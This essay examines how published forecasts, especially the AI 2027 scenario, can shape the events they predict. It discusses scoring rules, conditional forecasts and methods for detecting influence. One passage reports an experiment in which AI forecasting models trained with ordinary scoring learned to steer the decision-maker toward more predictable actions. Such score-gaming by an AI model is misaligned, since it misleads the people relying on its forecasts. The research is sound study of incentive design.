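In a second version of Chan's model, confident forecasts push the chance towards 50%, as when voters stay at home because their candidate seems certain to win. Honesty fails in this version too. Chan counts a report as honest if it matches the chance before anyone heard the forecast, but publishing the forecast usually changes that chance. A grader therefore has to choose between rewarding honesty about the chance before the forecast and accuracy about the chance after it. Oesterheld and colleagues choose accuracy,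 which seems more useful because readers live in the world after the forecast.

Oesterheld and colleagues also allow many more kinds of reaction. They show that for every strictly proper rule, there is a response function with one fixed point for which an accurate report does not get the best score. If the response function is smooth and drawn at random under fairly mild conditions, the best-scoring report is almost never accurate, leaving aside reports of exactly 0% or 100%.

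They then calculate how far the best-scoring report can be from the real chance it produces. If raising the published chance by one percentage point never moves the real chance by more than L points, the error under the Brier score is at most L/2. That is 25 percentage points when L is 0.5 and one point when L is 0.02. The logarithmic score has a lower limit, about 0.22 × L. When r(p) = 0.10 + 0.5p, its best report is between 5% and 6%, which is still far too low but better than the Brier score's 0%.

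This is reassuring about forecasts with little influence. If AI 2027 has affected investors and governments as little as the public evidence suggests, its authors would have had little to gain from reporting numbers they didn't believe. But this doesn't apply when an official acts only if a forecast passes 50%, because the real chance jumps at that point and no value of L is large enough.

For yes-or-no events, Oesterheld and colleagues found that a grader who knows a limit on L can design a proper rule under which the best report is as close to accurate as she likes. But every such rule makes accuracy far more important at some probabilities than at others. They compare one such rule to paying an expert millions of dollars for accuracy near two-thirds and a few cents for accuracy near one half.

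Even that remedy fails when there are three or more possible outcomes. Some error remains whichever proper scoring rule the grader uses, and when the forecast's influence is weak, the unavoidable error grows at least in proportion to L. This result applies to a forecast of the year AI will take over coding, because such a forecast has many possible outcomes.

A more practical approach is to reward forecasters for accuracy without letting any of them gain by influencing the outcome. Oesterheld and colleagues show that a prediction market comes close to this if each trader has little influence on the market's forecast. Such a trader can barely affect the event through the forecast, so she does best by betting on what she thinks will happen. This gives a crowd forecast an advantage over a famous scenario by five people, at least if no single trader dominates the crowd.

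All these results about incentives assume that the forecaster knows how people will react and cares only about her score. Neither is true of the AI 2027 team. Nobody pays them by Brier score, and they say they hope the story won't come true. But reputation works somewhat like a score, and a forecaster needs to know only the direction of her influence to see which way to bias her numbers.

### Forecasting what follows from each decision

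A forecaster can avoid some of these problems by making a conditional forecast, with a separate prediction for each policy, as in the Covid example. In Boeken and colleagues' simplified version, a wave of cases always comes without distancing and never comes with it. The forecaster therefore publishes a 100% chance of many cases without distancing and a 0% chance with it, and she is right whatever the policymakers decide. Her forecast still affects the number of cases, but it no longer affects the chance of many cases under either policy.

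This works only if the forecast has no other route to the outcome. Suppose her warning frightens many people into staying at home without an order, so that the chance of many cases if no order is given is really 60%. That branch now has its own response function, so the original problem returns. Boeken and colleagues prove that if all we know is which things influence which, a correct conditional forecast is guaranteed to exist only if the condition blocks every route from the forecast to the outcome. She could condition on how much people go out instead of on the government's order, but then she would need a number for each level of movement.

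The forecaster also has to separate causation from correlation. Governments tend to impose distancing where an outbreak is already bad, so places with distancing may have more cases even though distancing reduces them. A forecast of many cases given distancing could therefore be accurate but badly mislead an official deciding whether to impose it. She needs to know what would happen if she imposed distancing, rather than what usually happens where governments impose it.

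### The branch that nobody takes

Only one branch happens, so only one of the forecaster's numbers can be scored. Boeken and colleagues imagine a forecaster who finds jams on Route A hard to predict. She falsely announces a terrible jam there, so every driver takes Route B. She earns a good score for predicting the traffic on Route B, and nobody finds out that she was wrong about Route A.

An example adapted from Othman and Sandholm (2010) shows how much harm this can do. A company must choose between plan A, which has a 50% chance of success, and plan B, which has a 25% chance. It asks an expert about both and picks the one she rates higher. If she is honest, the company picks plan A, and her expected Brier loss is 0.25. If she says that plan A has only a 20% chance, the company picks plan B, and her expected loss falls to about 0.19. Her false forecast halves the company's chance of success,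 but she gets a better score and her forecasting looks accurate.

Othman and Sandholm proved that no symmetric scoring rule, meaning one that treats success and failure alike, can prevent this if the company always takes the plan that looks best. Boeken and colleagues proved more broadly that if a forecaster can influence which branch happens and the grader knows nothing about how, ordinary scoring rules can't guarantee honesty, even about the branch that happens. For example, if an honest report would always lead people to the less predictable branch and one particular lie would lead them to the other, the forecaster does best by telling that lie, even though the grader will see it.

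There are several ways round these results, and each gives something up.

Othman and Sandholm constructed a rule that works, and it has to treat success and failure differently. Boeken and colleagues discuss a simple way to do this, which is to pay the expert according to how well the chosen plan turns out. She then wants the company to choose the best plan, but has no reason to give an exact probability for it. Boeken and colleagues fix this by adding a bonus for accuracy, small enough that she would never recommend a worse plan to get it. This method requires the company to put a value on every possible result, which is easy for profits but very hard for the future of humanity.

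Yiling Chen and colleagues proposed in 2011 that the decision-maker choose partly at random, giving every option some chance of being picked. If plan B has a 5% chance, the grader multiplies the score of the forecast for plan B by 20 whenever the company picks that plan. The forecasts for each plan then count equally on average, whichever plan the expert makes look better. Hudson (2024) objects in *Joint Scoring Rules* that people often can't commit themselves to taking a terrible option, however rarely, and may not know the exact chances they gave each option, which the method requires.

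Hudson's own answer is to make forecasters compete. The company asks two or more experts and gives each her own accuracy score minus the average of the others' scores. If the company picks a plan that is easier to predict, every expert's accuracy score improves by the same amount, so nobody gains from steering it there. In the simplest version, the company believes the most favourable prediction for each plan. If one expert makes plan A look worse than it is, an honest rival can still get it chosen and outscore her. Hudson also proves that among symmetric rules, only those that make experts compete in this way can work.

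The table shows the expert's expected loss under each method. The accuracy bonus is worth 0.2 times as much as a success. In the last row, she faces one honest rival.

| Method | Honest about plan A | Says plan A has a 20% chance |
|---|---|---|
| Brier score for the chosen plan | 0.25 | 0.19 |
| Result plus a small bonus for accuracy | 0.55 | 0.79 |
| Partly random choice, reweighted | 0.44 | 0.53 |
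| Competition with an honest rival | 0 | 0.09 |

Hudson tested the competitive method by training small AI models to predict the results of eight possible actions. With ordinary training, the models learned to steer the decision-maker. They became more accurate about whichever action she took, less accurate about all eight actions overall, and less useful to her. Models trained to compete did not learn to steer. But this was a toy problem, and Hudson's proofs assume that all the experts know the same true probabilities. Real forecasters disagree because they know and believe different things. The method also gives experts only a weak reason to be honest about rejected options, since lying about them brings no benefit but may bring no penalty.

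Boeken and colleagues have another remedy for cases that repeat. The Brier score's problem comes from the part that depends on unpredictability, so they estimate that part and subtract it. Suppose a forecaster says that each of ten similar towns has a 20% chance of an outbreak if it imposes distancing, and three of them have one. The squared gap between 30% and 20% is 0.01. The grader subtracts 0.3 × 0.7 ÷ 9, or about 0.023, which leaves −0.013. A single result can be negative, but on average the result equals the squared gap between her forecast and the real chance, so she gains nothing by making the outcome more predictable.

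With only one town, the 9 becomes 0 and the calculation is impossible. The grader needs at least two outcomes in every branch she scores, and the world will get only one attempt at building superintelligence. Even with many cases, she can't use this method to choose between two fixed points, because honest forecasts of 0.1 and 0.95 would both have an average loss of zero.

### Making AI 2027's endings scoreable

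AI 2027's two endings resemble a pair of conditional forecasts, but they can't be scored as written. The committee, the company and the model are fictional, neither ending comes with probabilities, and almost nobody would survive the race ending to score it.

To fix this, the authors would first need a condition that could actually occur. For example, a leading American AI company might find strong evidence that its best model is misaligned, and then either stop using that model for research for at least 60 days or not. The authors would have to define strong evidence, name someone to judge it and set a deadline.

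They would also have to hold other circumstances constant. A company with a large lead is more likely to stop, and more likely to stay ahead whether or not it does. If the forecast ignored this, stopping would look safer than it is. In AI 2027 the Chinese company is two months behind at the time of the vote, so both branches could specify a lead of one to three months. In the slowdown ending, the President also uses emergency powers to give OpenBrain half of the world's AI computing power. The authors would have to say whether they think the vote would cause this or whether it is a separate assumption.

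Then they would need to ask questions that someone could answer soon after the decision, and give a probability for each answer in each branch. The numbers below are invented.

| Six months after the decision | If the company keeps using the model | If it stops |
|---|---|---|
| A Chinese company leads on an agreed set of tests | 10% | 40% |
| Outside investigators find that the model sabotaged safety research | 35% | 10% |
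| The company's research is at least twice as fast as before | 60% | 15% |

If the company stops and a Chinese company takes the lead, the first forecast in the right-hand column loses 0.36, and nothing in the middle column gets a score. Short deadlines also help meet the requirement that the forecast affect the outcome only through the decision. AI 2027 can also affect the outcome by influencing security teams, safety researchers and perhaps the models themselves. Those influences could matter a great deal over five years, but they probably matter less over six months. However, questions with such short deadlines don't cover the catastrophe that readers care about most.

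Competition looks like the most realistic way to keep forecasters honest about both columns. No government should decide at random whether to keep running a dangerous AI, and people disagree too much about the value of each result to base forecasters' pay on it. But the AI Futures Project and a more sceptical group could fill in the same table before the decision, and a grader could compare their scores. This would not guarantee honesty, because the groups' different beliefs would violate one of Hudson's assumptions, but it would stop either group from looking good merely because the company had taken the more predictable branch.

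The team has already done part of this. The odds published with AI 2040 give a separate chance of an AI takeover for each plan. Since August 2026, the project's timelines have been conditional on nobody deliberately slowing AI down. If a slowdown comes, those dates can't be scored, which would benefit a forecaster whose dates had begun to look too early. Publishing a second set of dates that assumes a slowdown would give readers something to score in that case.

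The chance that the company stops would remain a difficult number however well the authors wrote the table. Readers need it to work out their overall risk, but some of them may help decide whether the company stops, so a forecast of that chance could change the decision. An ordinary score for the forecast would therefore have all the faults of the Brier score in the first example. The authors could publish the forecast separately and leave it out of their score.

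## Separating accuracy from influence

A good scoring rule can remove a forecaster's reason to steer events, but it can't show whether a story that is already public did steer them. To find that out, a grader needs evidence about the people who read it. She can combine that evidence with ordinary grades in five steps:

1. Sort the scenario's claims by how far its readers control whether they come true.
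2. Trace each suspected effect from the reader to the decision.
3. Look for a common cause that produced both the prediction and the event.
4. Compare the claims that readers could affect with those they could not.
5. Give one verdict on accuracy and another on effects.

### Sorting claims by who controls them

Before looking at the results, the grader should sort the claims by whether the scenario's readers could affect the outcome. Otherwise, a grader who admires the scenario may decide that readers couldn't have affected any of the outcomes it predicted correctly.

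Most readers have little control over benchmark scores, but those at AI companies can train a model for a particular test. Sarma and colleagues warn that a high score may reflect such training rather than general ability.

Spending and valuations depend on decisions that a few people can make within weeks. OpenAI reached a valuation of $500 billion when a small group of investment firms bought shares from its staff. Government policy can change even faster, since a president can alter export rules with a signature. It is harder to tell how a scenario would affect model behaviour, because developers who read it can train their models not to do what it describes, but the models may also learn that behaviour from its text.

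Readers' control over an outcome also depends on its date. They could do almost nothing to change test scores in June 2025, two months after AI 2027 came out, but they might affect scores in 2028 by paying for datacentres in 2026. The grader should therefore sort each dated claim separately.

### Tracing a decision to its reasons

Political scientists use process tracing to explain single events, such as wars, that they can't repeat. They write down the steps by which a suspected cause would have worked, then look for evidence of each step. To judge whether AI 2027 influenced a decision, the grader would ask whether the decision-maker had read it, when she made the decision, what reasons she gave at the time, and whether other forecasters had already told her the same thing.

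Stephen Van Evera's *Guide to Methods for Students of Political Science* (1997) describes two tests that are especially useful for judging whether a scenario influenced a decision. An explanation that fails a "hoop test" is ruled out. For example, AI 2027 can't have influenced an official who had never heard of it, directly or through anyone else. A "smoking gun" is evidence that would be very surprising if the explanation were false, such as a memo from before the decision that gives the scenario as a reason.

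Suppose, with invented numbers, that a grader gives a 10% chance that AI 2027 influenced an official's decision. She then learns that the official had read it. He would certainly have read it if it influenced the decision, and there was a 30% chance he had read it if it didn't, so her estimate rises to 27%. Next she searches for a memo linking the scenario to the decision. She thinks she had a 20% chance of finding one if there was influence and a 1% chance if there was none. Finding a memo would raise her estimate to 88%, while finding nothing would lower it only to 23%. The public evidence about Vance resembles the case where she finds nothing, since he read the scenario but has not tied any decision to it.

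An evaluator has to decide when a forecast's influence could have started. Many people commented on drafts of AI 2027, so a company could have reacted before it was published in April 2025. Documents from the time are more reliable evidence of influence than later explanations. An official may cite a famous scenario to justify a decision she had already made, or leave out one that did influence her because it sounds like science fiction.

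### Event studies

When many people each react slightly to a forecast, they leave no memo showing its influence. An event study can still detect their combined effect by comparing price movements around a known date with normal ones. But other news may arrive on the same date, as it did with the Citrini essay. Studying many dates helps because unrelated news pushes prices up on some of them and down on others.

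*Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2026) examines 30 major model releases by four AI laboratories between November 2022 and December 2025. Yields on long-term US government bonds fell around the releases and stayed lower for weeks. The falls were concentrated around releases that were good news about the rate of AI progress, as measured by a crowdsourced forecast. Andrews and Farboodi think investors may be taking the possibility of transformative AI seriously.

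The effects estimated for releases in 2023 and 2024 call for caution. *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025) points out that they add up to 1.5 percentage points, which is puzzlingly large when yields averaged about 4.25%. Theory also suggests that long-term real interest rates should rise if people expect either extinction or complete abundance, because saving matters less in both cases.

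*Pricing Transformative AI* (2025), an earlier version of the work, found that yields began to move somewhat before the releases, perhaps because outside experts already had access to some of the models. It also explains that we can't use bond prices to tell hopes of abundance from fears of extinction, since extra money is worth very little in either future. AI 2027 has an ending of roughly each kind, so even if we could tell from prices that investors had reacted to it, we couldn't tell which ending they believed.

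An event study would have almost no chance of isolating the effect of AI 2027's launch on stock prices. The scenario came out on 3 April 2025, the day after President Trump announced tariffs on most of the world, and the S&P 500 fell by nearly 5% that day.

A forecaster's mistake can provide clearer evidence of influence, because it changes the forecast without changing the facts. On election night in 2018, the website FiveThirtyEight misread partial vote counts, and its live forecast briefly gave the Republicans a 60% chance of winning the House of Representatives. *Projecting Confidence* (Westwood, Messing and Lelkes, 2020) reports that the Republicans' odds on a betting site then rose above 50% and that US government bond yields jumped by 0.02 to 0.04 percentage points. Little else was happening in the markets at that hour. Bettors could have misread the same counts on their own, but the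 timing makes the forecast the more likely cause.

### An experiment on election forecasts

In an experiment, researchers decide at random who sees which forecast. The groups are then alike on average in everything else, so a difference in behaviour larger than chance would produce must come from the forecast.

Westwood and colleagues ran two experiments on forecasts like those that gave Hillary Clinton a 70% to 99% chance of winning in 2016. In one, 4,151 people read about an invented Senate race. Some saw their preferred candidate's expected vote share, some saw her chance of winning, and some saw both. Given the polls in the experiment, an expected 55% of the vote corresponded to an 87% chance of winning. People shown the vote share expected her to get 56.5% of the vote on average, while those shown the chance of winning expected 64.6%, which would be a landslide.

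About 93% of people said they would vote, whichever forecast they saw. But their answers had no consequences for them, so the researchers ran a second experiment with money at stake. They gave 1,171 people $15 each for a game of five elections and randomly assigned them to one of two teams in each round. Voting cost $1 and improved the team's chances. Players gained $2 if their team won and lost $2 if it lost. Before deciding whether to vote, they saw a forecast with randomly chosen numbers.

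| Forecast chance of winning | Change in voting compared with even odds | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 20 points from even odds | Down 3.4 points | 1.8 to 5.1 |
| 40 points from even odds | Down 6.9 points | 3.6 to 10.2 |

The forecast vote share had no detectable effect. How a forecaster expresses a prediction can therefore matter as much as what she predicts, and any comparison of a story with a probability should account for this.

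This is good evidence that a published probability can change behaviour, but weaker evidence that forecasts helped Clinton lose, as Westwood and colleagues think possible. In the game, they found no sign that being ahead discouraged voters more than being behind, and if the same proportion of each side stays at home, the result doesn't change. Their argument about 2016 therefore depends on Democrats having seen more of the forecasts, and the audiences of the main forecasting sites did lean left. A small imbalance would be enough to change a close result. If a forecast kept one Democrat in a hundred at home in a tied state, and no Republicans, the Democrats would lose by 0.5 percentage points, which is more than the 0.2 points by which Clinton lost Michigan.

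### Experiments on AI timelines

The political scientists Anil Menon and Baobao Zhang tested AI forecasts on 2,440 American adults (UC Merced, *Future Shock or Future Shrug?*, 2025). A control group received no timeline. Each of the others read that experts expected AI to threaten a wide range of jobs by 2026, by 2030 or by 2060.

UC Merced's *People Don't Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* (2025) reports that earlier forecast dates generally did not make people more worried about losing jobs, and they did not increase support for a universal basic income, retraining or limits on automation. Taken together, the three forecasts raised concern about unemployment but did not change views on policy. Only the group given 2060 was significantly more worried about job loss than the control group. The researchers suggest that a distant date may have seemed more credible.

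The experiment counts against the idea that an early date is enough to alarm the public. It is weaker evidence about the effect of AI 2027, which is far longer and more vivid and is mostly about losing control of AI. Menon and Zhang also ran the experiment in March 2024, when AI was much less capable. They surveyed ordinary adults, whereas the scenario's influence probably depends on a few officials and developers.

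People's beliefs can also be a poor guide to their actions. In an experiment with 2,872 customers of a large bank, Galashin (2023, *Essays on Economics of Beliefs*) provided expert forecasts of inflation and exchange rates and tracked credit card spending. The forecasts strongly changed customers' expectations but not their spending.

Indeed Hiring Lab, the research arm of a job-search site, describes nearly the reverse among Japanese workers. Those who saw an expert forecast of how many jobs AI would replace moved their own estimates only about 3% of the way towards it. Yet workers became notably more willing to use AI at work after seeing figures that suggested a higher risk of replacement. If they act on that willingness, the forecast will have helped to spread AI.

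Career choices might provide a better test, since AI 2027 may have affected them. *Anticipating AI* (Fossett, 2026) registers a randomised trial of how beliefs about AI progress affect what people decide to learn, with an end date of September 2026. The public registration gives no results and omits the design so that participants can't find out what the trial is testing.

The AI Futures Project could run its own experiment. If more congressional offices want to play its tabletop exercise than it can accommodate, it could choose among them at random, then compare the bills that the selected and unselected offices support over the following year. There would be too few offices to detect a small effect, but those offices are closer to the decisions in the scenario than a sample of the public.

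### Common causes

Suppose a company decides in 2024 to automate its research. A former employee includes the plan in a story in early 2025, and the company announces it that autumn. The story appeared before the announcement, but both resulted from the 2024 decision.

AI 2027 is especially open to this explanation, because Kokotajlo had worked at OpenAI and the summary that Manuel reposted lists expert feedback among the scenario's sources. The explanation probably applies to OpenAI's dated goals for automated research. Some plans were already public. In the story, OpenBrain is building the world's largest datacentres by late 2025. OpenAI and its partners had announced Stargate, a plan to spend up to $500 billion on American datacentres, in January 2025.

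Someone grading AI 2027 can look for its arbitrary details in later events, much as teachers who suspect copying look for shared mistakes. Two students can reach the right answer independently but are unlikely to make the same odd error. Similarly, a government could decide to set up a committee without any influence from the story, but if the committee had ten members and OpenBrain's mix of executives and officials, that would suggest somebody had borrowed from it.

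Inside knowledge also affects how to judge accuracy. A forecaster who knows a company's plans may predict the next two years very well, then lose her advantage for later events that nobody has planned. AI 2027's record for 2025 could partly reflect such knowledge, which would help less in predicting how a superhuman AI researcher would behave.

Earlier forecasts by other people are a useful but imperfect check. Sarma and colleagues note that forecasters and AI companies share social networks and incentives, which can lead them to make the same errors.

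### Four claims from AI 2027

If AI 2027 strongly pushed its readers towards the events it describes, the claims whose outcomes those readers control should have come true sooner, relative to the scenario's schedule, than the other claims. The table applies the first three steps to four claims.

| Claim | Who mainly decides | Accuracy | Evidence of influence | Other explanations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
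| OpenAI's annualised revenue reaches $18 billion by the end of 2025 | Customers | Slightly too low | None | Demand for chatbots and coding tools |
| An AI company is worth $500 billion in June 2025 | A few investors | Four months early | None in public | Investors had agreed to a record funding round before publication |
| A model scores 85% on SWE-bench Verified by mid-2025 | AI researchers | About 10 points too high | None, and readers had almost no time | Rising scores were already a trend |
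| The US and China race, with China about six months behind and merging its AI projects | A few leaders in each country | Gap about right, no known merger | Vance read it, but no known decision followed from it | Both governments' policies are older |

These results are the opposite of what strong influence would produce. Investors and political leaders could most easily have made the scenario come true, but the valuation arrived late and the Chinese merger apparently didn't happen. Revenue was the only one of the four to beat the forecast, and it depends on millions of customers who have mostly never heard of AI 2027.

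The comparison assumes that the authors were equally good at predicting both kinds of claim. They may have expected too much of investors, in which case the scenario could have made the valuation arrive sooner, but still later than predicted. To allow for this, a grader should also check whether the outcomes that readers control exceeded rival forecasters' expectations. But those forecasters also make large errors. Experts surveyed for the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* predicted that the best score on another coding test, LiveCodeBench Pro, would reach 33% by the end of 2030. An OpenAI model scored 33% on one set of its problems soon after the survey closed. Forecasts of coding scores can miss this badly in either direction, so AI 2027's error on SWE-bench is not a sign of influence.

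Opposite effects could also cancel out. If the scenario led one investor to buy AI shares and frightened another into selling, the price might not move, even though both had acted on the scenario.

A better comparison would use two claims about the same company. In AI 2027, the leading company reaches $55 billion in annualised revenue and a $2.5 trillion valuation in 2026, as Lifland and Kokotajlo note in their list of things to watch. That valuation is about 45 times revenue. OpenAI's valuation in October 2025 was about 25 times its revenue at the end of that year. Customers determine a company's revenue, and investors decide what multiple of it to pay, so if the scenario has persuaded investors, the multiple should rise towards 45. Good news about AI could also raise it, so the grader would still need documents showing why investors paid more.

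Four claims are too few to show much. If readers control two of them and can't affect the other two, the two they control would do best against the schedule one time in six even if the forecast had no influence, because there are six possible pairs. With four claims of each kind, the four that readers control would all do best by chance only once in 70 times, provided the claims were unconnected. But revenue and valuation are connected, because investors look at revenue. The table can therefore provide evidence against a very strong influence on these claims, but a modest one could easily go undetected.

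### Two verdicts

AI 2027 was close on revenue and on the gap between American and Chinese models, too early on the valuation, and far off on the coding test and the merger. There is no sign that it made any of these things happen sooner. That conclusion is fairly secure for revenue and the coding test, because readers could barely affect them, but much less secure for the valuation and the race, where the best evidence would be in private emails and briefings.

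Some effects don't correspond to any claim in the scenario. Lifland told AXRP that the response to AI 2027 was around the 90th percentile of what he had expected, and said that many people were getting into AI safety because of it. If he is right, this recruitment may be the scenario's largest effect. But he had a stake in thinking so, and nobody has counted these recruits or checked how many would have joined anyway.

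A single grade for both accuracy and influence would hide such effects. It would also penalise a warning that helped prevent what it predicted, and could reward a forecast that sped up the disaster it predicted.

### RAND's call for independent validation

In their RAND report, Sarma and colleagues use "reflexivity" to mean the way forecasts shape what they predict. They tell officials to treat AGI forecasts as inputs to a system that responds to expectations, rather than as neutral observations. They think the effect can sometimes help. A shared timeline can help people coordinate safety research, regulation and investment, much as the chip industry's road maps coordinated its suppliers. But optimistic or pessimistic stories can also reinforce themselves, or provoke regulation with unintended results.

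Sarma and colleagues discuss this briefly and offer no way to measure it. Their discussion also weakens one of their report's main findings. They say that surveys, prediction markets and models based on computing power have all moved towards earlier dates, and that agreement between independent methods strengthens the evidence for those dates. If the people behind those methods belong to the same networks and read the same scenarios, their agreement is weaker evidence.

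The report's recommendations on validation are more practical. Single teams or individuals usually produce the influential models, and outsiders have not systematically tried to reproduce the results or find errors in the code. Sarma and colleagues want independent groups to challenge the main assumptions, publish how the results change when the inputs change, and compare predictions with events as they happen. They would spread this work across universities, civil society, governments and international partnerships so that it can continue for years. AI 2027's timelines model was tested rigorously in this way, but only because a pseudonymous physicist chose to do it.

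These checks would mostly help in judging a forecast's accuracy. To judge its effects, the same groups could record who saw it before publication and when, and could ask investors and officials, before it comes out, about their plans. They could also ask the forecasters to predict their own influence, so that anyone could later compare the prediction with the results.

A grader looking for common causes should not treat RAND's report as a fully independent source on either AI 2027 or the companies whose progress it discusses. Language models made by OpenAI, Google and Anthropic drafted most of the report, while human researchers directed, checked and revised the text. The acknowledgements also thank Kokotajlo for his feedback. RAND disclosed both facts, and neither shows that the report is wrong.
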